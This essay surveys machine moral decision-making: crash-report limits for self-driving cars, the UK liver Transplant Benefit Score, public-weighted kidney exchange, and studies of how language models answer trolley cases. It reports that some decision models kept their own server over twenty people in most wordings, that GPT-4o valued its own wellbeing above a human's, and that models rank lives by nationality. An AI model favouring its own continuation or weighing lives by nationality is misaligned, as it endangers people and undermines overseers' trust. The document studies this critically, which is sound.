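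The report describes who moved where and who got hurt. It omits the other paths the planner generated, the risks it estimated for the pedestrian and the cyclist, and why the car stopped. In this case, those details probably wouldn't have revealed anything. But if a car had swerved away from two people and hit one, a report in the same form might record only that the car moved left and made contact with a pedestrian.

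Some dilemmas would produce no crash report. For example, a planner may pick the least bad of several dangerous paths, and the car may hit nobody because the person in its way jumps clear. Other dilemmas would appear in the records as minor collisions because the planner chose well. The federal database also gives only the most severe injury in each crash, so a search can't reliably distinguish a crash that injured one person from one that injured five.

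Blame is also a poor guide, because a blameless car can still have had a choice about whom to endanger. Many reports describe other people's mistakes, such as the Miami driver's U-turn. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Noah Goodall warns against treating the absence of legal liability as proof of ethical behaviour.

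To find out whether a crash involved a choice between people, an investigator would need the planner's logs, showing the paths the car considered and the risk to each person on each path. A car driven by one large neural network may not produce such logs. The investigator could instead reconstruct the scene in a simulator and test what would have happened if the car had braked, swerved or carried on. Companies already have much of the sensor data needed for this. NHTSA could ask them to state, for every serious crash, whether any available manoeuvre would have avoided harm and whether different manoeuvres would have endangered different people.

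### How common dilemmas could still be

Even if Waymo's cars have faced no forced choices between victims, that doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Suppose such dilemmas occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing none is given by

$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{271.3\ \text{million miles}},$$

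or about one dilemma per 90 million miles. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. If self-driving cars covered that distance, this rate would produce about 35,000 dilemmas a year.

The figure of 35,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be a handful. The limit also depends on treating every American mile as if it were a Waymo mile, driven by the same software at the same speeds. Waymo's miles are mostly on city streets, while a case like Nyholm and Smids's oncoming truck is more likely on a fast two-lane road. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed a dilemma and recorded it.

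A different calculation sets an upper limit for the worst cases without assuming that anyone looked for dilemmas. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death. If all three were dilemmas, which is very unlikely, the same method would give a limit of about one per 35 million miles, or roughly 91,000 a year across the country. This limit covers only dilemmas that end in serious injury or death, and it relies on Waymo having obtained the police reports it uses to identify those crashes.

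Neither ceiling is low enough to show that dilemmas are negligible, but both are small compared with everything else that goes wrong. At the lower ceiling, Waymo's cars would have faced about three dilemmas over the distance in which they had 182 injury crashes. Bringing that ceiling below 1,000 a year would take about 9.6 billion miles without a dilemma, about 35 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven. Checking the planner's logs for those 182 crashes would be much quicker, but it would miss any dilemma in which nobody got hurt.

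## Medical systems that rank patients

When a donated liver becomes available in the UK, software usually applies a formula that scores each suitable adult to five decimal places, then ranks them. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the system, had 781 people on its liver list in 2025. The website agediscrimination.info reported in 2023 that 69 people had died waiting for a liver in the previous year. NHSBT therefore has to make choices like the one in Foot's scarce drug case.

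### Who is offered a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the order of offers for livers from adults who have died by brain-stem criteria. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first. The next offers go to a few other urgent groups, including patients with a childhood liver cancer, and people who also need a second organ. If surgeons can split the liver, a child or small adult has first claim on the left lobe.

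For the remaining adults, the software draws lots between two lists. It has a 90 per cent chance of picking the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, which it ranks by the Transplant Benefit Score. Otherwise it picks the list for "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which it ranks by waiting time. The second list's 10 per cent chance reflects its patients' share of new registrations. Philosophers have proposed lotteries for choosing whom to save, and this system uses one in practice, although it chooses between groups rather than individuals.

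The software then offers the liver to a named patient, and the transplant centre has 45 minutes to accept or decline. The score is not used for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers go to a nearby centre, which chooses the patient.

### How the score works

Before adopting the scheme in 2018, its designers compared three rules. Allocation by need favours the patient who would die soonest without a transplant, allocation by utility favours the one who would live longest with it, and allocation by benefit favours the one whose life the transplant would extend most. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe simulating all three rules on past patients. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, allocation by benefit performed best because it reduced deaths on the waiting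 list and gave the most years of life overall. The need rule resembles maximin, and the benefit rule is close to harm minimisation.

The score uses sixteen facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, such as age and cause of death, so the same patient gets different scores for different livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* defines it as estimated five-year survival after a transplant minus estimated five-year survival on the list. In symbols,

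$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{transplant}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_{\text{list}}(t)\,dt$$

where each $S(t)$ is the patient's estimated chance of still being alive after $t$ years. The area under such a curve is the number of years, out of the next five, that the patient can expect to live.

Statisticians estimate both curves from the records of thousands of earlier patients. The second is harder to estimate because doctors used to give livers to the sickest people first, so many patients left the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. Uncorrected, the data would make waiting look safer than it was. The original model corrected for this by reweighting patients' records. Few people are still waiting after two years, so there was also little evidence about the later part of the curve. In 2021, a working group agreed to fill the gap with a curve estimated from other registries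 and known data.

### The effect on younger patients

Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live three of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 65-year-old can expect two without and 4.4 with. Their scores are the differences, 1.8 and 2.4, so the older patient gets the offer. The transplant might give the younger patient thirty extra years and the older patient ten, but the score doesn't count any years after the fifth. This limit acts as a moral rule about which years of life matter, yet PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data.

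The statement also quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, who found that the formula predicts more benefit as patients get older. Some older patients not ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list would have scored higher than many younger people with severe disease. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they become. According to a BBC report summarised by TechInformed, younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Younger people had also waited longer before 2018, but the gap had grown.

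A longer wait isn't necessarily unfair if the people waiting are in less danger. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the list became similar across ages. But patients also care about their quality of life while they wait, and the score counts a year in poor health as equal to a year in good health. One patient quoted in the joint statement waited more than three years and became too ill to work. Another, aged 27 at transplant, had secretly planned suicide in case life got any worse.

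The strongest complaint is that the five-year limit conflicts with one of the score's declared aims, which is to increase the years of life gained from each liver. A formula that covers only the first five years is a poor way to do that. Favouring older patients could be defensible if NHSBT's only aim were to prevent deaths in the next few years.

### The official reply and the review

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) replied, in agediscrimination.info's paraphrase, that it had to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible. Its own monitoring gives this only modest support. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares patients by the year they joined the list. In the years since 2018, between 6 and 12 per cent have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10 or 11 per cent before. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so a simple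 before-and-after comparison can't show how much the formula helped.

NHSBT has changed the score several times. It updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero for patients without cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) called for more transparency.

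A full review followed, and PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, responded to the draft recommendations in September 2025. Its response, *NLOS*, welcomed proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to count quality of life, and to give patients a tool for calculating their scores. The review also proposed an appeals process for patients who think they deserve higher priority. The charity complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

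The review is now complete. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe co-wrote the papers criticising the score, which is a good sign that NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) took the criticism seriously. But in July 2026 NHSBT's public description of the system, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still presented the benefit score as the method in use.

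The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times as long as adults for a heart. The old rules put them behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week.

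### Asking the public about kidneys

The liver score's designers were mostly specialists. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to get priorities from the public instead. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the other two but not both, so one of them must go without. An algorithm that only maximises transplants gives neither of them priority.

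The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about patients should or should not affect priority. Age was the most common answer, with 80 in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no such chance to reject a feature before making choices that involved it.

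Then 289 other people chose between fictional patients who differed in three ways:

- They were 30 or 70 years old.
- Before diagnosis, they had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day.
- They were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and everybody judged all 28. To turn the 8,092 answers into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score $p$ such that

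$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the first over the second about 81 per cent of the time. The old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer scored 0.003.

These scores measure how often people prefer one patient, not how much more that patient's life is worth. If they were treated as the values of lives, one patient in the top group would count for more than four otherwise identical patients who had once had skin cancer. Freedman and colleagues avoided this by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the way of achieving that number with the highest total score.

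The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. The ordinary algorithm matched about 62 per cent of each type of patient. The new one matched about the same share overall, but it matched the most favoured patients nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, since the others usually found a match anyway. When they replaced the weights with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results barely changed.

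So engineers may not need to know exactly how much more the public values one patient, as long as they know the order. The order is enough for breaking ties, but not for a car's planner, which has to compare a small risk to one person with a larger risk to another. The experiment also shows that a tie-breaker can matter a lot. Someone who drank heavily before falling ill might accept "we only use this to break ties" without realising how much it would cut their chance of a kidney. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they say should involve patients, donors and doctors.

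### Language models in triage

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. In 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA launched In the Moment, a programme that studies whether algorithms could make such decisions in ways that people would trust, even where experts disagree.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios for testing language models, based partly on interviews with experts. Each scenario offers several answers, labelled as high or low on one of six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. The researchers tell the model which level to aim for, and it passes if it picks the matching answer. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses the high and low levels of all six attributes as twelve targets in military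 triage.

One of the targets is low fairness, so a model can pass by being unfair when told to. A perfect score would therefore show that users can control the model's priorities, which is useful, but not that its decisions are good. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured. The unmodified model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. After a prompt asking for high moral desert, it treats the other person first, giving their greater "moral merit" as the reason.

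That change is a problem because it is so easy to make. NHSBT set up a working group in November 2019 to consider updating the liver score, ran 14 simulations, and changed the estimates almost three years later. A hospital using a language model for triage could change its priorities in a minute by editing a sentence in the prompt, perhaps without anybody noticing that it had rewritten its policy on whom to save. Hospitals would need to treat the prompt as an allocation rule, with a version number, a date and somebody's approval, as NHSBT does with its liver policy.

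### Scarce livers and unavoidable crashes

A patient who doesn't get a liver dies of liver disease, but a cyclist hit by a swerving car dies because the car swerved. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it may accept comparing expected outcomes to allocate livers but not to steer cars. Public tolerance of a benefit score is therefore weak evidence that people would accept a harm-minimising car. The comparison is closer when the car, like Foot's tram driver, must hit somebody whatever it does.

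German law forbids a car to weigh people by age, while the liver score includes age and the new heart rule openly favours children. Age helps to predict who will benefit from a transplant, and doctors know a patient's exact age, whereas a car would have to guess it from a camera image.

Doctors also have blood tests and the patient's history, and they learn afterwards how long each transplant recipient lived. NHSBT can use thousands of these outcomes to check and correct its predictions. Crashes that force a choice between people are so rare that a carmaker has almost no data to learn from.

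Patients wait months for a transplant, which leaves time for appeals. In the United States, a national board can change a patient's liver priority, and according to UNOS, which has long run the country's organ-matching system, a separate team hears appeals. British patients still couldn't appeal against their ranking in 2025. A pedestrian can never appeal before a car acts, although people can challenge the car's general rule in advance, but only if the company has published it.

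### Whether a formula can be governed

The UK scheme shows that a public body can put an explicit trade-off between lives into software and run it for years while keeping the power to change it. Writing the rule down also made its faults easier to find, because Attia and colleagues could run the formula for patients of different ages and see who was disadvantaged. A similar bias would have been much harder to prove when surgeons in seven centres used their own judgement.

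A mistake in a single formula affects everybody at once. In September 2019, an untested software change altered how many patients the system named for offers, and NHSBT took eight days to remove it. PSC Support calls the livers that bypass the score a "lifeline" for some of its members, because doctors can use them to help patients whom the formula ranks too low. It wants doctors to keep that discretion until a new formula has been shown to work.

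Publishing a rule doesn't make it understandable either. The liver policy lists the 22 facts used in the score but not how much each one counts. Its October 2025 version still includes hospital status, without noting that this hasn't affected the scores of patients without cancer since 2023.

Changes should be technically easier to make in self-driving cars than in organ allocation. Waymo updated thousands of cars within weeks of its freeway incidents in May 2026, while liver patients have waited years for changes that officials had already agreed. But NHSBT has a committee that examines who gains and who loses, using data broken down by age and disease. No regulator publishes comparable figures on how a company's driving software divides risk between passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

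## How language models answer trolley cases

Language models are much easier to examine than driving software, because anyone can type a trolley case into one and read the answer. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave the Moral Machine's crash scenarios to models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Like people, the models mostly spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be more extreme than people's. Researchers have since run many similar tests, and small details of a test can change the answers a great deal.

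### How a test works

A researcher describes the case in a short text, called a prompt, and asks the model to pick one of two options. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the researcher repeats the question and counts how often each option comes up. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* uses this count to measure certainty. A model that picks the same option 95 times in 100 counts as more certain than one that picks it 60 times, however confident their answers sound.

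A careful researcher also varies details that shouldn't affect the answer. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the researcher has to test both orders. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier claims about language models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

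Models often refuse to choose, so researchers sometimes force an answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* repeated the question and told the model to pick one of the available options. Other researchers write the beginning of the answer and let the model finish the sentence. A forced answer, like a click on the Moral Machine website, can't show whether whoever answered would rather have treated both groups equally.

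### Comparisons with human answers

The largest of these tests covers 19 models and 107 languages. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 crashes in the style of the Moral Machine, translated them with Google Translate and presented each in both orders, which makes 98,440 prompts. They then compared six preferences with those of the Moral Machine's visitors, such as how often each model spared the young over the old. Their misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of figures:

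$$\text{MIS} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(p_k^{\text{human}} - p_k^{\text{model}}\right)^2}$$

A score of 0 is a perfect match, and the worst possible score is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it nearly always chose the same side. For example, it spared humans over pets every time.

It is strange to penalise a model for always agreeing with the majority. Suppose 75 per cent of people favour the same side on each of the six features. A model that always chose that side would be 0.25 away from the human figure on every feature, for a score of about 0.61. A model that tossed a coin would get the same score. A model does well on this measure by reproducing the disagreements within a crowd, which might be useful for simulating a survey but not for advising somebody.

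Most models' preferences varied clearly between languages, but they were generally no further from human preferences in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues also tested five paraphrases of each prompt on two Llama models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions got the same answer in 76 per cent of cases, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected by chance. The answers were therefore not random, but in about a quarter of cases they depended on the phrasing.

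*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 27 cases from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online collection where visitors have cast more than 100 million votes. The cases range from the classic switch case to one in which a trolley is heading for five lobsters. Each of 14 models answered every case ten times, once without moral guidance and nine times with instructions to follow an outlook such as utilitarianism or family loyalty, for a total of 3,780 answers.

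| Instruction | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| No guidance | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology (following moral duties) | 63% | 14% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Without guidance, even the models closest to public opinion matched the majority in only 59 per cent of cases, or about 16 of the 27. Random guessing would match 13 or 14. The human figures need caution because the paper reports support for sacrificing yourself to save five people as 38 per cent in one place and 82 per cent in another. That mistake doesn't affect the more important result, which is how much the models' answers changed with their instructions. A company can more than halve how often a model pulls the lever by adding one line about family loyalty to the model's instructions.

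### One question, several wordings

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley cases than GPT-4o did. o1-mini is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers asked whether better reasoning might be making models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

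The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem without describing it, and its question was "Should I pull the lever?" A second version included a full description of the case, and the question in a third was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model answered in favor of killing one person to save five.

| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
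|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

Only 14 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to that prompt favoured pulling the lever, but 69 per cent were refusals or took no clear side. When the prompt described the case, all its answers favoured pulling the lever. Reasoning therefore made no clear difference in the switch case. It may matter more in the footbridge case, where the two reasoning models' answers often favoured pushing the man when the prompt described the scene.

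Himmelreich treats the versions as equivalent, which isn't quite right for the third. In 1985, Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley, which does not mean that he should. A model could call an action permissible and not recommend it without contradicting itself. But this distinction can't explain why GPT-4o's answers changed when the prompt simply described the switch case. It also isn't a very convincing defence of GPT-4o mini, which said yes even to a version of the switch case in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings.

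GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. It answered yes to the original switch prompt 30 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent on 14 March, although Himmelreich used the same model version and wording. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or something else on its servers. A test result may therefore be out of date within days, even if the company hasn't announced a new model.

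### Putting a price on lives

Some researchers go further and use a model's choices to estimate how much it values different people's lives. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another. They gave each outcome a utility that made the choices as predictable as possible, then fitted a curve for each group $X$:

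$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

$N$ is the number of people saved, $b_X$ is the utility of saving one of them, and $a_X$ determines how quickly utility rises with the number. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people saved at which the two utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also placed a higher value on its own wellbeing than on that of a middle-class American.

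The ten-to-one figure is easy to misread because it depends on the weight the model gives to the number of people saved as well as to their nationality. Suppose doubling the number saved adds 0.3 to the utility, and saving one Japanese person adds 1 more than saving one American. The number of Americans would have to double about 3.3 times to make up the difference, so the exchange rate is about ten Americans to one Japanese person. If each doubling added 0.6 instead, the same preference for saving Japanese people would give a rate of about three to one.

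In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a five-point scale that included "No preference". It chose that answer for every pair. When they removed the middle option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Bigman and Gray had found much the same thing in people, most of whom chose equal treatment when that was an option.

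This result doesn't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased. *Utility Engineering* had already noted that the model may deny favouring one country if asked directly. A system that has to offer one bed to one of two patients can't answer "no preference", and in the kidney exchange simulations a tie-breaker had a large effect on who got a transplant. But the designers could settle ties by lot, and would have good reason to if the model's choices between otherwise equal patients followed nationality.

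The size of the bias also depends on the wording. The original prompts didn't make clear that choosing one group meant the other would die. In a rerun that stated this explicitly, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika has said that letting a model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to one to one.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, question whether a single set of utilities can describe a model's judgements. They asked models what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $10 for one item and $6 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $4. The models' answers were too inconsistent for a single utility function to summarise them faithfully. The questions were about purchases rather than deaths, but an exchange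 rate between lives relies on the same kind of consistency.

At least some of the bias is real, since it remained with the clearer wording. But the precise ratios are much less trustworthy than the finding that a model can favour some nationalities when it has to choose.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It presents every pair in both orders, but with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Most questions are about which person, company or country the model trusts or would like to see gain influence. The rankings may reveal political leanings, but they don't measure how much the models value different lives.

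### Twenty people or a server

Decision models are a new kind of AI model that produce a choice with a probability instead of writing text. They are fast and cheap, so developers can use them for large numbers of small decisions inside other software. In October 2026, the software writer Zach Landes tested fourteen of them, beginning with the classic switch case (Landes, 2026, *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*). Jev, the best known of these models, sacrificed one person to save five, and 11 of the other 13 did so in most wordings.

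Landes then put the model's own server on the side track and twenty people on the main one. He wrote the question in 24 ways and described the consequences in two orders, which gave 48 versions. For each version, he averaged a model's scores over its recorded runs. If the average score for pulling the lever was 0.5 or less, he counted the model as keeping its server and letting the people die.

| Model | Versions in which it kept its server, out of 48 |
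|---|---|
| Von | 47 |
| Kev-4B | 43 |
| JevK5 | 42 |
| Clef-flash | 35 |
| Nimble 9B | 29 |
| Mapika 2B | 22 |
| Strands 2B | 22 |
| SemIf | 17 |
| Jev | 16 |
| Laya (an untuned baseline) | 10 |
| Clef | 4 |
| Winnow-12B | 4 |
| Verdict | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 |

Landes calls these figures "descriptive counts" because the 48 versions are not 48 independent trials. Each wording appears twice, and a phrase that trips up a model in one order may well do so in the other. If the versions were independent, Jev's 33 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the two orders always produced the same answer, there would be only 24 independent observations, and the margin would be about 19 points. Both margins assume that the wordings were a random sample of the ways people might ask, which they weren't. The table can't show that Jev is better than SemIf, but the difference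 between Von and GPT-6 Luna is too large to be explained by a few unlucky phrases.

In an example with five people, rewording the prompt was enough to change Jev's answer. Its scores for pulling the lever were 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72 in three runs of one prompt, but 0.40, 0.41 and 0.36 with a shorter prompt that mentioned the damage to the server first. Landes points out that he changed both the length and the order, so the example doesn't show which one mattered. The scores varied little between runs of the same prompt, so repeating only one prompt would have made Jev look more reliable than it was.

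The counts alone don't justify calling this self-preservation, because a model may be bad at working out which option destroys what. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to compare these results with those for somebody else's server or an empty crate. Jev also chose more often to push its server off a footbridge to save five people, in 40 of 48 versions, and GPT-6 Luna chose to in all 48.

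Landes's test has a big advantage over most trolley tests because its right answer is obvious. Foot and Thomson would both save the twenty people, and so would a car following any of the proposed rules. A model that chooses the server in a third of wordings is therefore unreliable, whichever answer to the trolley problem is correct.

### From answers to actions

All of these tests record a model's responses to a story, which may be easy to recognise as a test. Ding and colleagues told each model that it was about to see a trolley problem, and the original prompt in Himmelreich's experiment began by naming the problem. Models are trained on text that includes many discussions of these cases, so a familiar prompt may produce a familiar verdict that would not carry over to a real decision described in ordinary business language.

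Moral choices in real work can also come in a series, each with consequences. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted an experiment in which people could give up money to reduce the electric shocks someone else received. The experiment tests whether one answer predicts later ones, though it isn't a trolley case, since the choice is between another person's pain and the participant's own gain. Eleven models either stated once what they would do or decided repeatedly how much to spend.

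When the models made a single decision, they kept almost nothing, an average of £0.36 or £0.55 depending on how much detail the story contained. When they decided trial by trial, they kept an average of £7.28. This fell to £4.86 when the text also described how the victim's hand moved after each shock. GPT-4o kept nothing in the single decision, £8.14 over the series, and £3.19 when the text described the hand. Two of the Qwen models gave up all the money every time.

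This is good evidence that a noble answer to one question doesn't guarantee similar behaviour later, but the design exaggerates the effect of the repeated trials. The single question was "What would you choose to do?", while the repeated one was "How much do you choose to spend this trial?" The second asks for an amount of money, which may lead a model to compromise. The comparison with people is also shaky, because according to the paper's introduction, people kept less money when the pain was real, but according to its results, they kept more as the situation became more concrete.

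Zhang and colleagues suspect that models respond to surface cues about harm. They cite a 2025 paper by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed what the paper calls amplified cognitive biases, including a stronger preference for inaction than people had. In a follow-up, most models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

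*MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark that uses ranked lists of moral norms to grade agents that act step by step. Its sample ranking for the footbridge case puts avoiding personal force above saving many people, and its sample ranking for Transplant puts avoiding intentional killing first. A high score would mean that an agent follows the ranking, which someone has to choose before the test.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's stated preferences motivate it. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, including saving people of different nationalities and religions. The resulting rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, so the preferences were coherent within that format. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition.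 The researchers told each model that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low.

The promise made no detectable difference. In blind comparisons, other models preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since they preferred the text from a model told to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time. These results count against the fear that a model's ranking of lives is a hidden goal it works towards.

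But it doesn't show that the ranking is harmless. A bias can affect which of two groups a model recommends helping even if the model has no motivation. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' stated preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Test answers therefore seem more likely to predict what a model recommends than how hard it works or what it tries to bring about.

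### The question in the executive order

In 2024, critics of Google's Gemini asked it whether someone should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic champion, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini said no. According to Gizmodo, some of Donald Trump's supporters began using the question to test how "woke" a model was.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order issued on 23 July 2025, gives the answer as an example of ideological bias, without naming the model. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It doesn't prescribe an answer to any dilemma, and companies can meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations.

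Gemini's answer was bad, since almost nobody thinks avoiding an insult is worth a nuclear war. But it was weak evidence about the model, and even weaker evidence about how it would handle an emergency. One answer to one wording can't show how often a model gives that answer, and no chatbot will ever have to stop a war with an insult. The question was politically useful because it was embarrassing to get such an obvious answer wrong.

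Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous researcher, used exchange rates between lives to compare how models value people by race, sex, religion, politics and sexuality. The media company Pirate Wires published the results under headlines about political bias. A company that trains a model should want to know about such patterns, but ratios obtained by forced choice have the same weaknesses whether the lowest-valued group is Americans or capitalists.

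OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, include a version of the misgendering question put to Gemini as an example, and OpenAI wants its models to put preventing the war first. On more practical matters, the Model Spec often relies on fixed limits. The October 2025 version forbids detailed instructions for making dangerous weapons "regardless of context" (OpenAI, 2025). This resembles the constraint in Transplant more than harm minimisation, because the model is supposed to refuse even somebody who claims the instructions would save lives.

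In a 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI says that it doesn't train models to use the company's own view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey. It says that doing so would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a sensible reason not to build a general theory of sacrifice into a chatbot, but OpenAI still had to make a moral judgement about which requests deserve an absolute ban.

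### When an answer could matter

Language models' answers to trolley cases matter least for self-driving cars, the machines that made such cases famous. A car's planner compares numerical risks rather than interpreting a written story about a tram. Even if a car's software included a language model, the model's answer to a written dilemma would be poor evidence of how the car would brake.

Advice is a more realistic concern. People ask chatbots about care for a dying parent, or whether to report a colleague, and a model that leans towards inaction or one moral theory will lean the same way in a great many conversations. Himmelreich worries less that reasoning is turning models into utilitarians than that they are utilitarian by default, and that people may accept their answers without noticing that another wording would have produced a refusal. Companies can reduce this risk by having the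 model explain the considerations on each side.

The answers matter most when software acts on them without a person checking. A hospital might use a model to rank patients, or an emergency call centre might use a decision model to choose which call gets the next ambulance. Jev's scores suggest that the order of facts on a form could affect who gets help first.

A call centre could test for this before using the model by taking real past calls, swapping the order of the details, changing the callers' nationalities, and counting how often the model's choice changed. It would need to repeat the test after every update, including changes to the supplier's servers. OpenAI's responses include a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the server configuration. Himmelreich didn't record it during his experiment and now recommends that others do.

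## Whether bias, addiction and weapons are more urgent

A call centre can check whether its model favours callers of one nationality, and remove any bias it finds, without taking a side on any trolley case. Some critics think this kind of work deserves the attention that trolley cases have been getting. Others have argued similarly for road safety, traffic design and limits on corporate power.

### The argument and who has made it

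The argument has three premises:

1. The public, researchers and regulators have limited attention for the ethics of AI.
2. Some other harm is larger than anything at stake in trolley cases, or is already happening.
3. Discussing trolley cases takes attention away from that harm.

If all three premises are true, people should spend less time on trolley cases. Critics leave the third premise unsupported more often than the other two. Without it, the argument shows only that something else matters more, which is true of most subjects people study.

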